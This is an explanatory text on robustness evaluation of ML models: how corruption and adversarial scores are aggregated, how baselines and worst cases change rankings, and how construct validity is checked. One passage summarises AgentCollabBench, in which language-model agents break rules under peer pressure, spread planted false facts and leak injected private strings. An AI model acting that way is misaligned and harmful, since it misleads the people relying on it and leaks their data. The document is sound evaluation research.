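Differences in how closely the test perturbation resembles something in the training data explain much of the apparent conflict between these findings. Patch Gaussian trained a network on noise, so its benefits were largely limited to noise-like corruptions. Broader augmentation methods kept more of their improvement on new corruptions, probably because a wider range of transformations is more likely to include a similar one. Mintun and colleagues found that adding dissimilar transformations did little harm as long as a similar one was present.

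Broad pre-training may work partly in the same way. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found pictures with the kinds of noise, blur and compression used in ImageNet-C. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen similar images. The team therefore designed six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures. Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C differed widely on the new distortions.

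Unlike ImageNet-C-bar, the new test was designed to be harder. The team set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard model could only guess, so lower scores on the test don't prove that robustness failed to carry over. The best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human participants, so exposure to similar images can't easily explain all the benefits of broad pre-training.

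Robustness to other perturbations doesn't reliably carry over to attacks, because an attacker looks for whatever the training did not cover. In the earlier COVID-19 example, a deliberately chosen pattern fooled the classifiers far more often than random noise of the same magnitude. Robustness to attacks doesn't reliably carry over to distribution shift either. Corso and colleagues found that adversarial training had no consistent effect on distribution-shift robustness across their three tasks. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes cases in which robustness to distribution shift decreases. Its theoretical analysis links the effect to how easily a model can separate the features and how strongly irrelevant features correlate with the label.

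### Inferences about an untested perturbation

If the untested perturbation closely resembles one the system handled well, an evaluator can reasonably expect some robustness to carry over. The distance measure and the overlapping score can both help judge the resemblance. A small direct test is still worthwhile, because distance predicted error poorly for some corruptions and was apparently misleading for one type of noise.

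A high robustness score is little evidence of how a system will handle a perturbation unlike anything in training or testing. The system may even do worse than a standard model, as three of the four robust models did on borders and covered squares. If a language model is highly accurate on an easy task, its answers will probably stay the same under ordinary rewording, but an evaluator can't use accuracy to determine which of two accurate models is more consistent.

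If the threat model allows an attacker to blur an image, the system's accuracy under attack can't be higher than its accuracy on blurred images. Low accuracy on ordinary blur is therefore evidence that the system is vulnerable to attack, though high accuracy is not evidence of safety.

An evaluator with results for several kinds of perturbation can also measure the carry-over by leaving out one kind at a time and checking how well the others predict it. Mintun and colleagues recommend a similar split for developers, with methods tuned on some corruptions and results reported on dissimilar ones. The leave-one-out check is informative only if the untested perturbation is about as similar to the tested ones as each of those is to the rest. In ImageNet-C, leaving out one of the three noises would overestimate the carry-over, because the other two would remain.

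## How are aggregate robustness scores calculated, and what do they assume?

Most aggregate robustness scores are either averages or worst cases. To compute an average, the evaluator must decide how much each corruption, attack or input counts, and good results on some can offset bad results on others. A worst-case score counts only the most damaging result. The same test results can therefore rank two models in either order, depending on how the evaluator combines them.

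### Mean corruption error, step by step

The usual score for ImageNet-C, the test set with 15 types of corruption at five severities, is the mean corruption error (mCE). Hendrycks and Dietterich define it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*:

1. Run classifier $f$ on the test images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and record its error rate $E_{s,c}^f$.
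2. Average the five error rates for each corruption to get $\bar E_c^f$, and divide by the same average for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The result is the corruption error:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\bar E_c^f}{\bar E_c^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

3. Average the 15 corruption errors:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower scores are better. On brightened images, for example, AlexNet's average error is 56.5% and ResNet-50's is about 32%, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 57. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is likewise relative to AlexNet and isn't an error rate. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61% of the corrupted images and AlexNet about 79%.

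Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. But the division also sets weights, because the mCE is a weighted sum of the model's average errors:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\sum_c w_c\,\bar E_c^f,\qquad w_c=\frac{1}{15\,\bar E_c^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

AlexNet's average error ranges from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise, so one percentage point of error on brightness changes the mCE 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. This difference in weight comes from AlexNet's relatively low error on brightened images, not from a judgment that brightness matters more in use.

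The test behind the mCE also includes every corruption type and severity equally often. Hendrycks and Dietterich's own definition of corruption robustness instead averages over corruptions according to how often they occur in the real world. Three of the 15 types are noises, and training on one noise helps a great deal with the others, so a method that reduces noise errors gets credit for much the same improvement three times. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) describes a related problem in language-model benchmarks. Removing questions that were too similar to others often moved accuracy in the separate subject areas closer to the overall average, so the average represented them better.

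Gains on one corruption can also offset losses on another. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) treats a model with a lower mCE than the baseline as more robust, but this is true only on average. VGG-11, an older network, has an mCE of 93.5 but makes 7% more errors on pixelated images than AlexNet, the baseline.

An average score can show that a change that helps with some corruptions makes a model less robust overall. When Hendrycks and Dietterich put a noise filter in front of ResNet-50, its mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the filter blurred fine detail in images with other corruptions, and that this outweighed the gains on noisy ones. The filter might still be worthwhile for a camera that is always used in poor light, but we can't tell that from the mCE.

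### Relative mCE

A model can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate on clean images. To measure how much accuracy the corruption itself costs, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error before they divide:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\bar E_c^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f}{\bar E_c^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The relative mCE is the average of this quantity over the 15 corruptions. (This follows Wang and colleagues, who subtract the clean error at every severity. The original formula lacks the brackets that would make this clear, but its published figures fit this version.)

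The table compares four networks. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the error on each corruption.

| Network | Clean error | Error on corrupted images | Increase in points | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 79% | 35 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 67% | 37 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 65% | 39 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
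| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 61% | 37 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

VGG-19 beats ResNet-18 on mCE but loses to it on relative mCE. VGG-19 is still the better choice for classifying corrupted images, since it makes fewer errors on them. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, networks improved steadily on mCE but got slightly worse on relative mCE, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed.

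Relative mCE is misleading without the clean error beside it. A model that guesses at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time on clean and corrupted images alike, so its relative mCE is zero, a perfect score.

The hidden weights are also more uneven in the relative mCE than in the mCE. AlexNet's error rises by 13.0 points on brightened images and 48.8 points under impulse noise, so a point of error on brightness counts almost four times as much as a point on impulse noise. A single corruption can therefore dominate the score. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative mCE of 117.9, which is 17.9 points above AlexNet's, and JPEG compression alone accounts for almost half of that difference.

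### How the baseline can reverse a ranking

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, the mCE would be a plain average of error rates. But the choice of baseline can determine which of two models ranks first. Suppose model A errs on 45% of noisy images and 45% of blurred ones, while model B errs on 60% and 32%.

| How the errors are pooled | Model A | Model B | Better model |
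|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 45% | 46% | A |
| Divided by baseline errors of 90% (noise) and 60% (blur) | 0.625 | 0.600 | B |
| Divided by baseline errors of 60% (noise) and 90% (blur) | 0.625 | 0.678 | A |

In the second row, for example, model B scores $\tfrac12(60/90+32/60)=0.600$. Neither model has changed between the rows.

To see when the order reverses, write the difference between the two scores as

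$$S_A-S_B=\sum_c w_c\,(E_c^A-E_c^B)=-15\,w_{\text{noise}}+13\,w_{\text{blur}}$$

with errors in percentage points. Model B wins when this is positive, which happens when blur has more than $15/13\approx1.15$ times the weight of noise. Since each weight is proportional to one divided by the baseline's error, B wins whenever the baseline errs at least 1.16 times as often on noise as on blur.

If A has a lower error than B on every corruption, every term in the formula's sum is negative, so A wins under any positive weights. If each model is better on at least one corruption, the terms have both signs, and putting enough weight on a corruption where the losing model does better reverses the order.

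The rule also helps to judge how secure a ranking is. ResNet-50 has a lower error than ResNet-18 on all 15 corruptions, so it has a lower average error under any positive weights. VGG-19 with batch normalisation has a lower error than ResNet-18 on 12 corruptions and a higher error on three (glass blur, elastic distortion and pixelation). Reversing the order of their average errors would require weighting those three about five times as heavily as the other 12. AlexNet's weights differ by a factor of only 1.6, so using another ordinary baseline would probably not reverse the order, but choosing weights for an application with many pixelated images might.

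Multiplying the 15 ratios together and taking the 15th root, instead of averaging them, makes the ranking independent of the baseline, because the baseline's errors then scale every model's score by the same factor. In the example with two corruptions, this geometric mean is 45% for A and $\sqrt{60\times32}\approx43.8\%$ for B, so B ranks higher with any baseline. The method still involves a judgement about weights, because a fall in error from 2% to 1% counts as much as a fall from 80% to 40%.

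Some rankings change little under such adjustments. *SPQR* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether a model's safety training survives later harmless adaptation. Doubling the weight on robustness in its composite score left the ranking the same, and changing a parameter in the robustness formula gave a rank correlation of 0.973 with the original. The same three methods ranked highest in both cases. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), however, finds that under the arithmetic mean, someone could help a chosen model by manipulating a small share of a benchmark's datasets. The mean is harder to manipulate after an adjustment for how much room the model had to improve.

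mCEs are also hard to compare across papers when their baselines differ. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, note that researchers had used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C, and they took their AlexNet errors from another team's paper. They used a different baseline for a smaller set of images. They also report the plain average error, which needs no baseline. One of their networks has an mCE of 65.5 and an average error of 51.9%.

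### Average over attacks, or worst case for each input

Averaging makes sense for corruptions that occur by chance, but less sense for attacks, because an attacker can try several on the same input and use whichever works.

Suppose two attacks each break 3 of 10 inputs. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack, is 70% for each, so the average is also 70%. If both attacks break the same three inputs, accuracy against an attacker who can use both is 70% too. If they break six different inputs, it is 40%. For $k$ attacks with robust accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_k$, the accuracy against all of them together lies within

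$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i-(k-1)\Big)\ \le\ a_{\text{joint}}\ \le\ \min_i a_i$$

Joint accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, so the average over attacks is never below the joint accuracy and is often well above it.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a tool that measures joint accuracy by counting an image as broken if any of four attacks succeeds. Two of the attacks follow the model's gradient and adjust their own step size. They use different measures of error because the gradient of the usual one can be almost zero when the network is very confident. The third attack also uses gradients, but looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth makes random changes without using gradients.

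The table gives the robust accuracy of three networks that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks came from Madry and colleagues, from Wang and Zhang, and from Pang and colleagues.

| Attack | Madry | Wang and Zhang | Pang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, usual error measure | 44.75% | 69.62% | 89.48% |
| Gradient, alternative error measure | 44.28% | 29.73% | 0.00% |
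| Smallest perturbation | 44.75% | 29.10% | 0.00% |
| Random changes | 53.10% | 66.77% | 35.82% |
| Average of the four | 46.7% | 48.8% | 31.3% |
| Joint accuracy | 44.04% | 26.93% | 0.00% |

The Wang and Zhang network is slightly more robust than the Madry network by the average, but much less robust by joint accuracy. The Pang network averages 31.3% even though an attacker could break it on every image. Adding an attack that never works would raise any of these averages but leave joint accuracy unchanged.

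Using the strongest single attack gives a closer estimate but can still miss failures. For the Wang and Zhang network, accuracy under that attack is 29.10%, and the other three attacks cause errors on a further 2.2% of the images. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 networks. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight.

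Some scores are a compromise between an average and a worst case. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) sorts each model's results by risk and averages the worst one, three or five, alongside the ordinary mean. This keeps milder results from hiding a few severe failures, but someone still has to choose how many results to include.

### What the RobustBench leaderboard leaves out

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack to rank defences on a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*. They ran the tests themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures, and fixed the maximum size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, for example, the main ranking lets an attack change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark because it needs no tuning and combines different kinds of attack, according to *Reducing information dependency does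 not cause training data privacy* (2026).

To keep the scores reliable, the leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence:

- **Models whose gradients are generally zero**, because three of the four attacks rely on gradients. Thermometer encoding falls into this group.
- **Models with random steps**, because their answer to the same image can vary. A defence that resizes each image at random is an example.
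- **Models that solve an optimisation problem for each input**, because calculating their gradients is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard. They accepted this because standard attacks tend to overestimate the robustness of the excluded models, and each model would need an attack designed for it.

The scores of the remaining models are still upper bounds. In AutoAttack's evaluation of one network, the random attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, to 18.50%, after the gradient-based attacks had finished. This can be a sign that the score is still too high. When Croce and colleagues ran the random attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning when the random attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the others, and the leaderboard has a separate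 column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Even those figures could be too high. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) tested 45 leading defences from the leaderboard with new combinations of attacks and improved on the best known evaluation in 29 cases.

Each ranking also covers only one kind and size of perturbation. Fischer and Alemi compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one under two attacks that were about equally hard for the trained network. One attack limited the change to each pixel, and the other limited the total change across the image. Under the total limit, the ordinary network had 66% accuracy and the trained one had 45.7%. Under the per-pixel limit, the ordinary network's accuracy was 8%. A stronger search for perturbations might lower all these figures, but a ranking under one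 limit can't be used in place of a ranking under the other.

The leaderboard shows accuracy on clean images but doesn't include it in the robustness score. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared the clean accuracy of 98 CIFAR-10 models with that of the best ordinary model. The 98 models were 12.0 points lower on average, and the ten most robust were 5.9 points lower. One leading model classifies 93.6% of images correctly when they are clean and 75.28% under attack. A buyer who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer a less robust model that makes fewer mistakes on clean images.

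RobustBench also ranks models on common corruptions, using plain average accuracy instead of mCE. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on either kind of ranking "does not guarantee the safety" of a model in use.

### Classes that disappear in the total

Even a score that uses the worst case for each input usually averages over inputs, which can hide a class that fails often. Silva and colleagues report results for each class in their test of the network intrusion detector. One attack, with its outputs repaired to fit the table's format, changed 9.4% of the model's 1,000 predictions. Class 0 is normal traffic, and the other three classes are types of intrusion.

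| Original prediction | Records | Predictions changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 (normal) | 263 | 14 | 5.3% |
| Class 1 | 260 | 15 | 5.8% |
| Class 2 | 428 | 50 | 11.7% |
| Class 3 | 49 | 15 | 30.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 94 | 9.4% |

The rate for class 3 is more than three times the overall rate. With only 49 records, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 45%, but even the lower end is well above the rate for any other class. Because the class is small, it has little influence on the overall rate. Even if the attack had changed all 49 predictions, the overall rate would have risen only to 12.8%.

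The 9.4% also combines errors with different consequences. Of the 94 changes, 59 made an intrusion look like normal traffic, which would matter most to a security team. Another 14 raised a false alarm, and 21 confused one type of intrusion with another.

Weak classes are also common in tests where every class is the same size. On CIFAR-10, *GF-Score* (2026) found that cats were the least robust class in 13 of 17 models, while automobiles were the most robust in 10. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy generally had smaller relative differences between classes, but some training methods produced noticeably larger differences than others with about the same average. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports a training method that improves results for cats and deer but slightly worsens them for some of the stronger classes. An evaluator might count this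 as progress when looking at the weakest class but not when looking at the average.

### From "robust" to "not robust" with one model

AURORA, the tool that Silva and colleagues used, combines several of these choices in one score:

$$\text{score}=100-\frac{\text{DAASR}+\text{DAMR}+\text{AD}}{3}$$

- **DAASR** is the distance-adjusted attack success rate. It measures how often an attack produces the label that the attacker wanted, with less credit for implausible inputs.
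- **DAMR** is the distance-adjusted misclassification rate. It measures how often the prediction changes at all, with the same adjustment.
- **AD** is attack deterioration, the percentage of the model's clean accuracy that the attack removes.

All three run from 0 to 100. AURORA labels scores up to 20 "not robust" and scores from 61 to 80 "robust".

With attacks suited to tabular data, AURORA gave the intrusion detector a score of 65 ("robust") when it averaged over all attack methods, but 13 ("not robust") when it used the strongest method for each of the attacker's objectives. Both scores came from the same tests. One of the four methods changed no predictions. If its zeros were included in all three averages, leaving it out would lower the 65 to about 53, which AURORA labels "moderately robust".

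The score of 13 is still not a worst case in AutoAttack's sense, because AURORA uses the one method that is strongest over the whole test set, not the strongest for each input. An attacker who could switch methods between inputs might do even better.

Two of the three parts, the misclassification rate and attack deterioration, were also nearly the same, because the model was 99.3% accurate on clean data and almost every changed prediction was a new error. For A2PM, the strongest untargeted attack, they were 89.2 and 88.6. Equal weights therefore count general misclassification about twice and targeted success once.

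The distance adjustment can make a model look safer when the evaluator uses unsuitable attacks. With the unconstrained methods, which put impossible values in the table, the detector scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case. AURORA almost entirely discounted those attacks in the first two parts of the score because they were unrealistic, so a poor test produced scores much like those of a robust model. Silva and colleagues warn against reading these scores as evidence of robustness.

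### The case for one score and the case for a profile

A single score lets researchers compare many models in the same way. Croce and colleagues started RobustBench when more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples existed and it was often unclear which defences worked. With one standard test, researchers could see which training methods had improved robustness and by how much. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed set of corruptions partly to stop researchers from changing the criteria or picking favourable results. A developer choosing among hundreds of versions of a model also needs a rule for ranking them, and a score defined in advance is better for this than an impression formed afterwards.

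A profile gives the results separately, for example by corruption, attack or class. It shows whether one model is better in every category or only overall, and lets users weight the results to suit their own conditions, as the Stanford team advised for its holistic reliability score. But profiles are harder to compare, and a developer with 15 results can advertise only the best one. Results for small classes are also noisier than the overall score.

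Evaluators can publish an aggregate score together with the separate results used to calculate it. RobustBench ranks models by their average accuracy on corrupted images and also provides results for each corruption type and severity. A hospital whose scanner often produces blur but little noise could use those results to calculate its own ranking, giving more weight to blur, which it couldn't do from the averages alone.

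## What would show that a robustness score measures robustness?

An evaluator can calculate a robustness score correctly, publish every result behind it and still have measured something else, such as general accuracy. Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test score measures the property it is said to measure. Evaluators can gather evidence of a robustness score's construct validity in four ways: trying the score on cases where they already know the answer, checking whether it gets worse as a perturbation gets stronger, comparing artificial changes with real ones, and testing whether the score predicts behaviour under new conditions.

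### A property and its stand-in

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply ideas about measurement from the social sciences to machine learning. They call an unobservable property a construct, and the procedure that turns it into a number its operationalisation. One of their examples is software that American healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra care. The care is meant for patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict costs instead. A patient with poor access to doctors costs less than an equally ill patient with good access. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Predicting costs perfectly would not have fixed this. Accuracy on artificially blurred X-rays is likewise only a proxy for accuracy on X-rays from another hospital's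 scanner.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish validity from reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar measurements. They describe a teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, which suggests that the measure was unreliable. Robustness tests on stored images rarely have this problem, because the same model gets nearly the same score on the same images each time, but that score may still measure something other than robustness.

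Validity is a matter of degree and has several aspects. A valid score should cover the whole property (content validity) and agree with sound measures of the same property (convergent validity). It should not track unrelated properties (discriminant validity), and should predict things that depend on the property (predictive validity). Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can create a false sense of security. For example, two corruption tests that both consist mostly of noise would probably agree, even if neither resembled the conditions of use.

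In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The paper names robustness among the properties that need evidence of construct validity, but only 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented any. While 78.2% defined what they were measuring, nearly half of those definitions were contested, and 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

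*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that AI evaluators have given construct validity limited attention, and models how the problem compounds across the stages of an automated pipeline.

### Cases with a known answer

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, tested two scores for the stability of explanations, such as maps of the pixels behind a prediction. If $e(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$, MAX-Sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation among inputs close to $x$:

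$$\text{MAX}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|<\epsilon}\;\|e(x')-e(x)\|$$

AVG-Sensitivity is the average change over a random sample of nearby inputs. For both, zero means perfect stability and higher values mean less.

For the stable case, the researchers trained a decision tree on 50,000 synthetic images of simple shapes. A tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, so they could read the true explanation from the tree. MAX-Sensitivity and AVG-Sensitivity were both 0.000, as expected. For the unstable case, they replaced the explanations and predictions with random numbers. They expected both scores to be 1.0 but got 0.011 and 0.010 respectively, which most readers would take to mean near-perfect stability.

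The cause seems more likely to be a problem of scale than the restriction to a small neighbourhood, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame. The formula is not capped at 1 and should give a value well above 1 for random maps like these, so the software may have divided the differences by something large, such as the magnitude of the image. The small neighbourhood is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two random maps differ just as much for neighbouring images as for distant ones.

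The scores did separate the two cases, since the confidence intervals for the random explanations exclude zero. But a reader who sees only a score of 0.01 can't tell that random explanations would score the same. Evaluators could fix this by always reporting the score for random explanations next to the real one.

The explanations used as the stable case might also be unstable, because even a correct explanation of a decision tree can change abruptly when one pixel crosses a threshold. An explanation that is identical for every image would have been a safer choice. The researchers acknowledge that such tests can expose a bad measure but can't show that a measure works in realistic cases.

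### A stronger perturbation and a worse score

Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCollabBench*, checked whether four scores respond to the strength of a disturbance. The scores describe teams of language-model agents that pass messages to one another:

- **Instruction decay** is the share of turns in which an agent breaks a rule after other agents encourage it to.
- **Consensus pollution** is the share of later responses that rely on a false fact planted with one agent.
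- **Leakage** is the share of private text strings from one task that reappear in the next.
- **Tracer durability** is how far an identifier travels through the team before it gets lost. Unlike the other three, it is better when higher.

The researchers set a matching disturbance to low, medium and high levels for each score and collected 150 results. The rank correlation in the table is positive if the score tends to rise with the disturbance and negative if it tends to fall.

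| Score | Disturbance | Low | Medium | High | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction decay | Peer pressure | 6.8% | 9.7% | 13.9% | 0.211 (0.055 to 0.359) |
| Consensus pollution | Plausibility of the false fact | 40.1% | 59.5% | 81.1% | 0.411 (0.246 to 0.552) |
| Leakage | Intensity of the injected material | 7.2% | 11.0% | 26.1% | 0.146 (−0.023 to 0.308) |
| Tracer durability | Separation between agents | 72.7% | 60.5% | 36.0% | −0.313 (−0.455 to −0.141) |

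All four averages moved in the expected direction. Average leakage more than tripled, but the interval for its rank correlation contains zero, so the correlation alone doesn't establish a relationship. Both results are possible if a minority of tasks produce most of the leaks. In the benchmark's main runs, at least three quarters of the tasks had no leaks with any of the four models tested.

Mazumder and colleagues' main evidence of construct validity is that all four directions are correct. If the scores were unrelated to the disturbances, this would happen by chance about one time in 16. The three intervals that exclude zero are stronger evidence, but they come from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

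A score can also respond correctly to a disturbance while mostly measuring general ability. To check for this, Mazumder and colleagues compared how each score ranked the four models with the models' order on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human preferences. The rank correlation was 0.8 for three of the scores and 0.4 for leakage. With only four models, a random order would reach 0.8 or more one time in six, so the comparison can't show whether the scores are distinct from general ability. They did not test whether the scores predict failures in use, which they leave to future work.

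### Artificial changes and repeat scans

In radiomics, researchers calculate features from medical scans, such as the average brightness or texture of a tumour, and use them to predict how patients will fare. A feature is of little use if it changes whenever the patient is repositioned and scanned again. The direct test is to scan each patient twice, but this takes time and may add radiation. *Assessing robustness of radiomic features by image perturbation* (Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues, 2018) examines whether artificial changes to a single scan can identify the same unstable features as a second scan.

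They calculated 4,032 features from CT scans of two groups of patients, and measured the stability of each feature with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\text{variance between patients}}{\text{variance between patients}+\text{variance between repeats}}$$

A feature counted as stable if its ICC was at least 0.90, meaning at most a tenth of its variation came from repeating the measurement. The researchers compared the repeat scans with 18 artificial methods, which rotated or shifted the image, added noise, altered the outline of the tumour, or combined several of these. A false positive is a feature that was stable under the artificial changes but not across the repeat scans. All percentages in the table are shares of the 4,032 features.

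| | Lung cancer (31 patients) | Head and neck cancer (19 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable across repeat scans | 73.5% | 34.0% |
| Stable under added noise | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| False positives, average of 18 methods | 7.8% | 30.3% |
| False positives, recommended combination | 3.3% | 10.0% |

Adding noise alone was almost useless as a test because nearly every feature passed. Zwanenburg and colleagues recommend a combined test that adds noise, shifts the image, grows or shrinks the tumour outline, and randomly redraws its edge.

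The head and neck group had more unstable features to miss, which explains part of the difference between the groups. The average method missed 29% of the unstable features in the lung group and 46% in the head and neck group, while the recommended combination missed 12% and 15%. However, a researcher who keeps only the features that pass needs to know what share of those are unstable. For the recommended combination, that share was 7% in the lung group and 33% in the head and neck group.

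A method's success in one group was also a poor guide to its success in the other. Rotating the image and redrawing the outline gave the fewest false positives in the lung group (2.6%) but gave 24.0% in the head and neck group. The researchers recommended their combination after comparing all 18 methods on these same patients, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

Repeat scans are an imperfect reference too. The lung patients had both scans within 15 minutes on the same scanner with the same settings, which may have hidden some instability. The head and neck patients had theirs up to four days apart with different settings. Their ICCs were imprecise, with 95% intervals 0.35 wide on average, so the 0.90 threshold may have misclassified many features. Some of the false positives could therefore come from errors in the reference.

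### Do synthetic tests predict natural shifts?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, the largest of the four studies, tested whether robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise, predicts robustness to natural distribution shifts. It evaluated 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 types of corruption, images redrawn in other artistic styles, and attacks. The seven natural shifts included a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set called ImageNetV2, household objects in unusual scenes, and neighbouring frames of a video.

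Accurate models tend to do better on almost any test, so two scores can agree simply because both reflect accuracy. To remove this influence, the researchers defined effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy would predict:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),\qquad \beta(x)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big)$$

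- $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set, and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one.
- $\beta$ is the baseline, a curve fitted to ordinary models that nobody had trained for robustness.
- $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ stretches the scale near 0 and 1 so that the relationship becomes a straight line, and $\operatorname{expit}$ reverses it.
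- $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of that line.

Suppose model A falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. If the baseline has $w=1$ and $b=-0.5$, it predicts 70.8% for A and 84.5% for B. The effective robustness is then +4.2 points for A and −8.5 for B. But B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, so a buyer who cared only about those images should still choose B.

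The researchers therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a developer applies a robustness technique to a model. A useful technique should improve both effective and relative robustness. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points. They were less accurate on those frames than the same type of network without the training, but the gap was smaller than their low ordinary accuracy would suggest.

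The baseline fitted very well, with ordinary accuracy explaining almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on two of the other natural shifts. Most robustness techniques gave no effective robustness on the natural shifts, and synthetic robustness scores predicted natural robustness weakly at best. Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, but it did not always help. A model trained on 11,000 classes of images had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million images had −0.23 points.

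Jensen and colleagues' objection that the new task may be harder does not apply to ImageNetV2, because people are about as accurate on its images as on the original ImageNet images. However, the findings cover only image classifiers available by 2020, and a synthetic test designed to imitate a particular natural shift might better predict robustness to that shift.

Effective robustness also has a weakness, because the choice of standard test set can change which models seem more robust. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models seemed more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the standard test set, but the ImageNet models mostly seemed more robust when the standard was a YFCC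 test set. A model scores lower on a standard test set that doesn't match its training data, so the baseline predicts a lower accuracy on the shifted test set, and the model's actual accuracy there looks high by comparison.

Shi and colleagues instead predict the shifted accuracy from two standard test sets, one for each source of training data:

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

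In a related comparison, they used a shifted version of CIFAR-10 to test ImageNet models and models trained on CIFAR-10. The average effective robustness of the ImageNet models fell from 3.91 points with one standard test set to 0.56 with two, and the average prediction error fell from 2.22 points to 0.95. The new method also reduced the apparent advantage of CLIP models, which learn from images and their captions. Its main drawback is that the evaluator needs a test set that matches each source of training data, which is hard to build if a developer doesn't disclose the source.

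### How the usual scores fare

Accuracy on corrupted images, the basis of mean corruption error, generally passes the dose-and-response check because it falls as the corruption becomes more severe. But it predicts poorly, because robustness to synthetic shifts is only weakly linked to robustness to natural ones.

Whether a score gives the right result on a case with a known answer depends on what "robust" means. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image has an output that no perturbation can change, but its mean corruption error is very poor because nearly all its answers are wrong. That result is right if robustness means continuing to work, but not if it means staying the same. Relative mean corruption error would give both this classifier and random guessing a perfect score, which is wrong if robustness means continuing to work.

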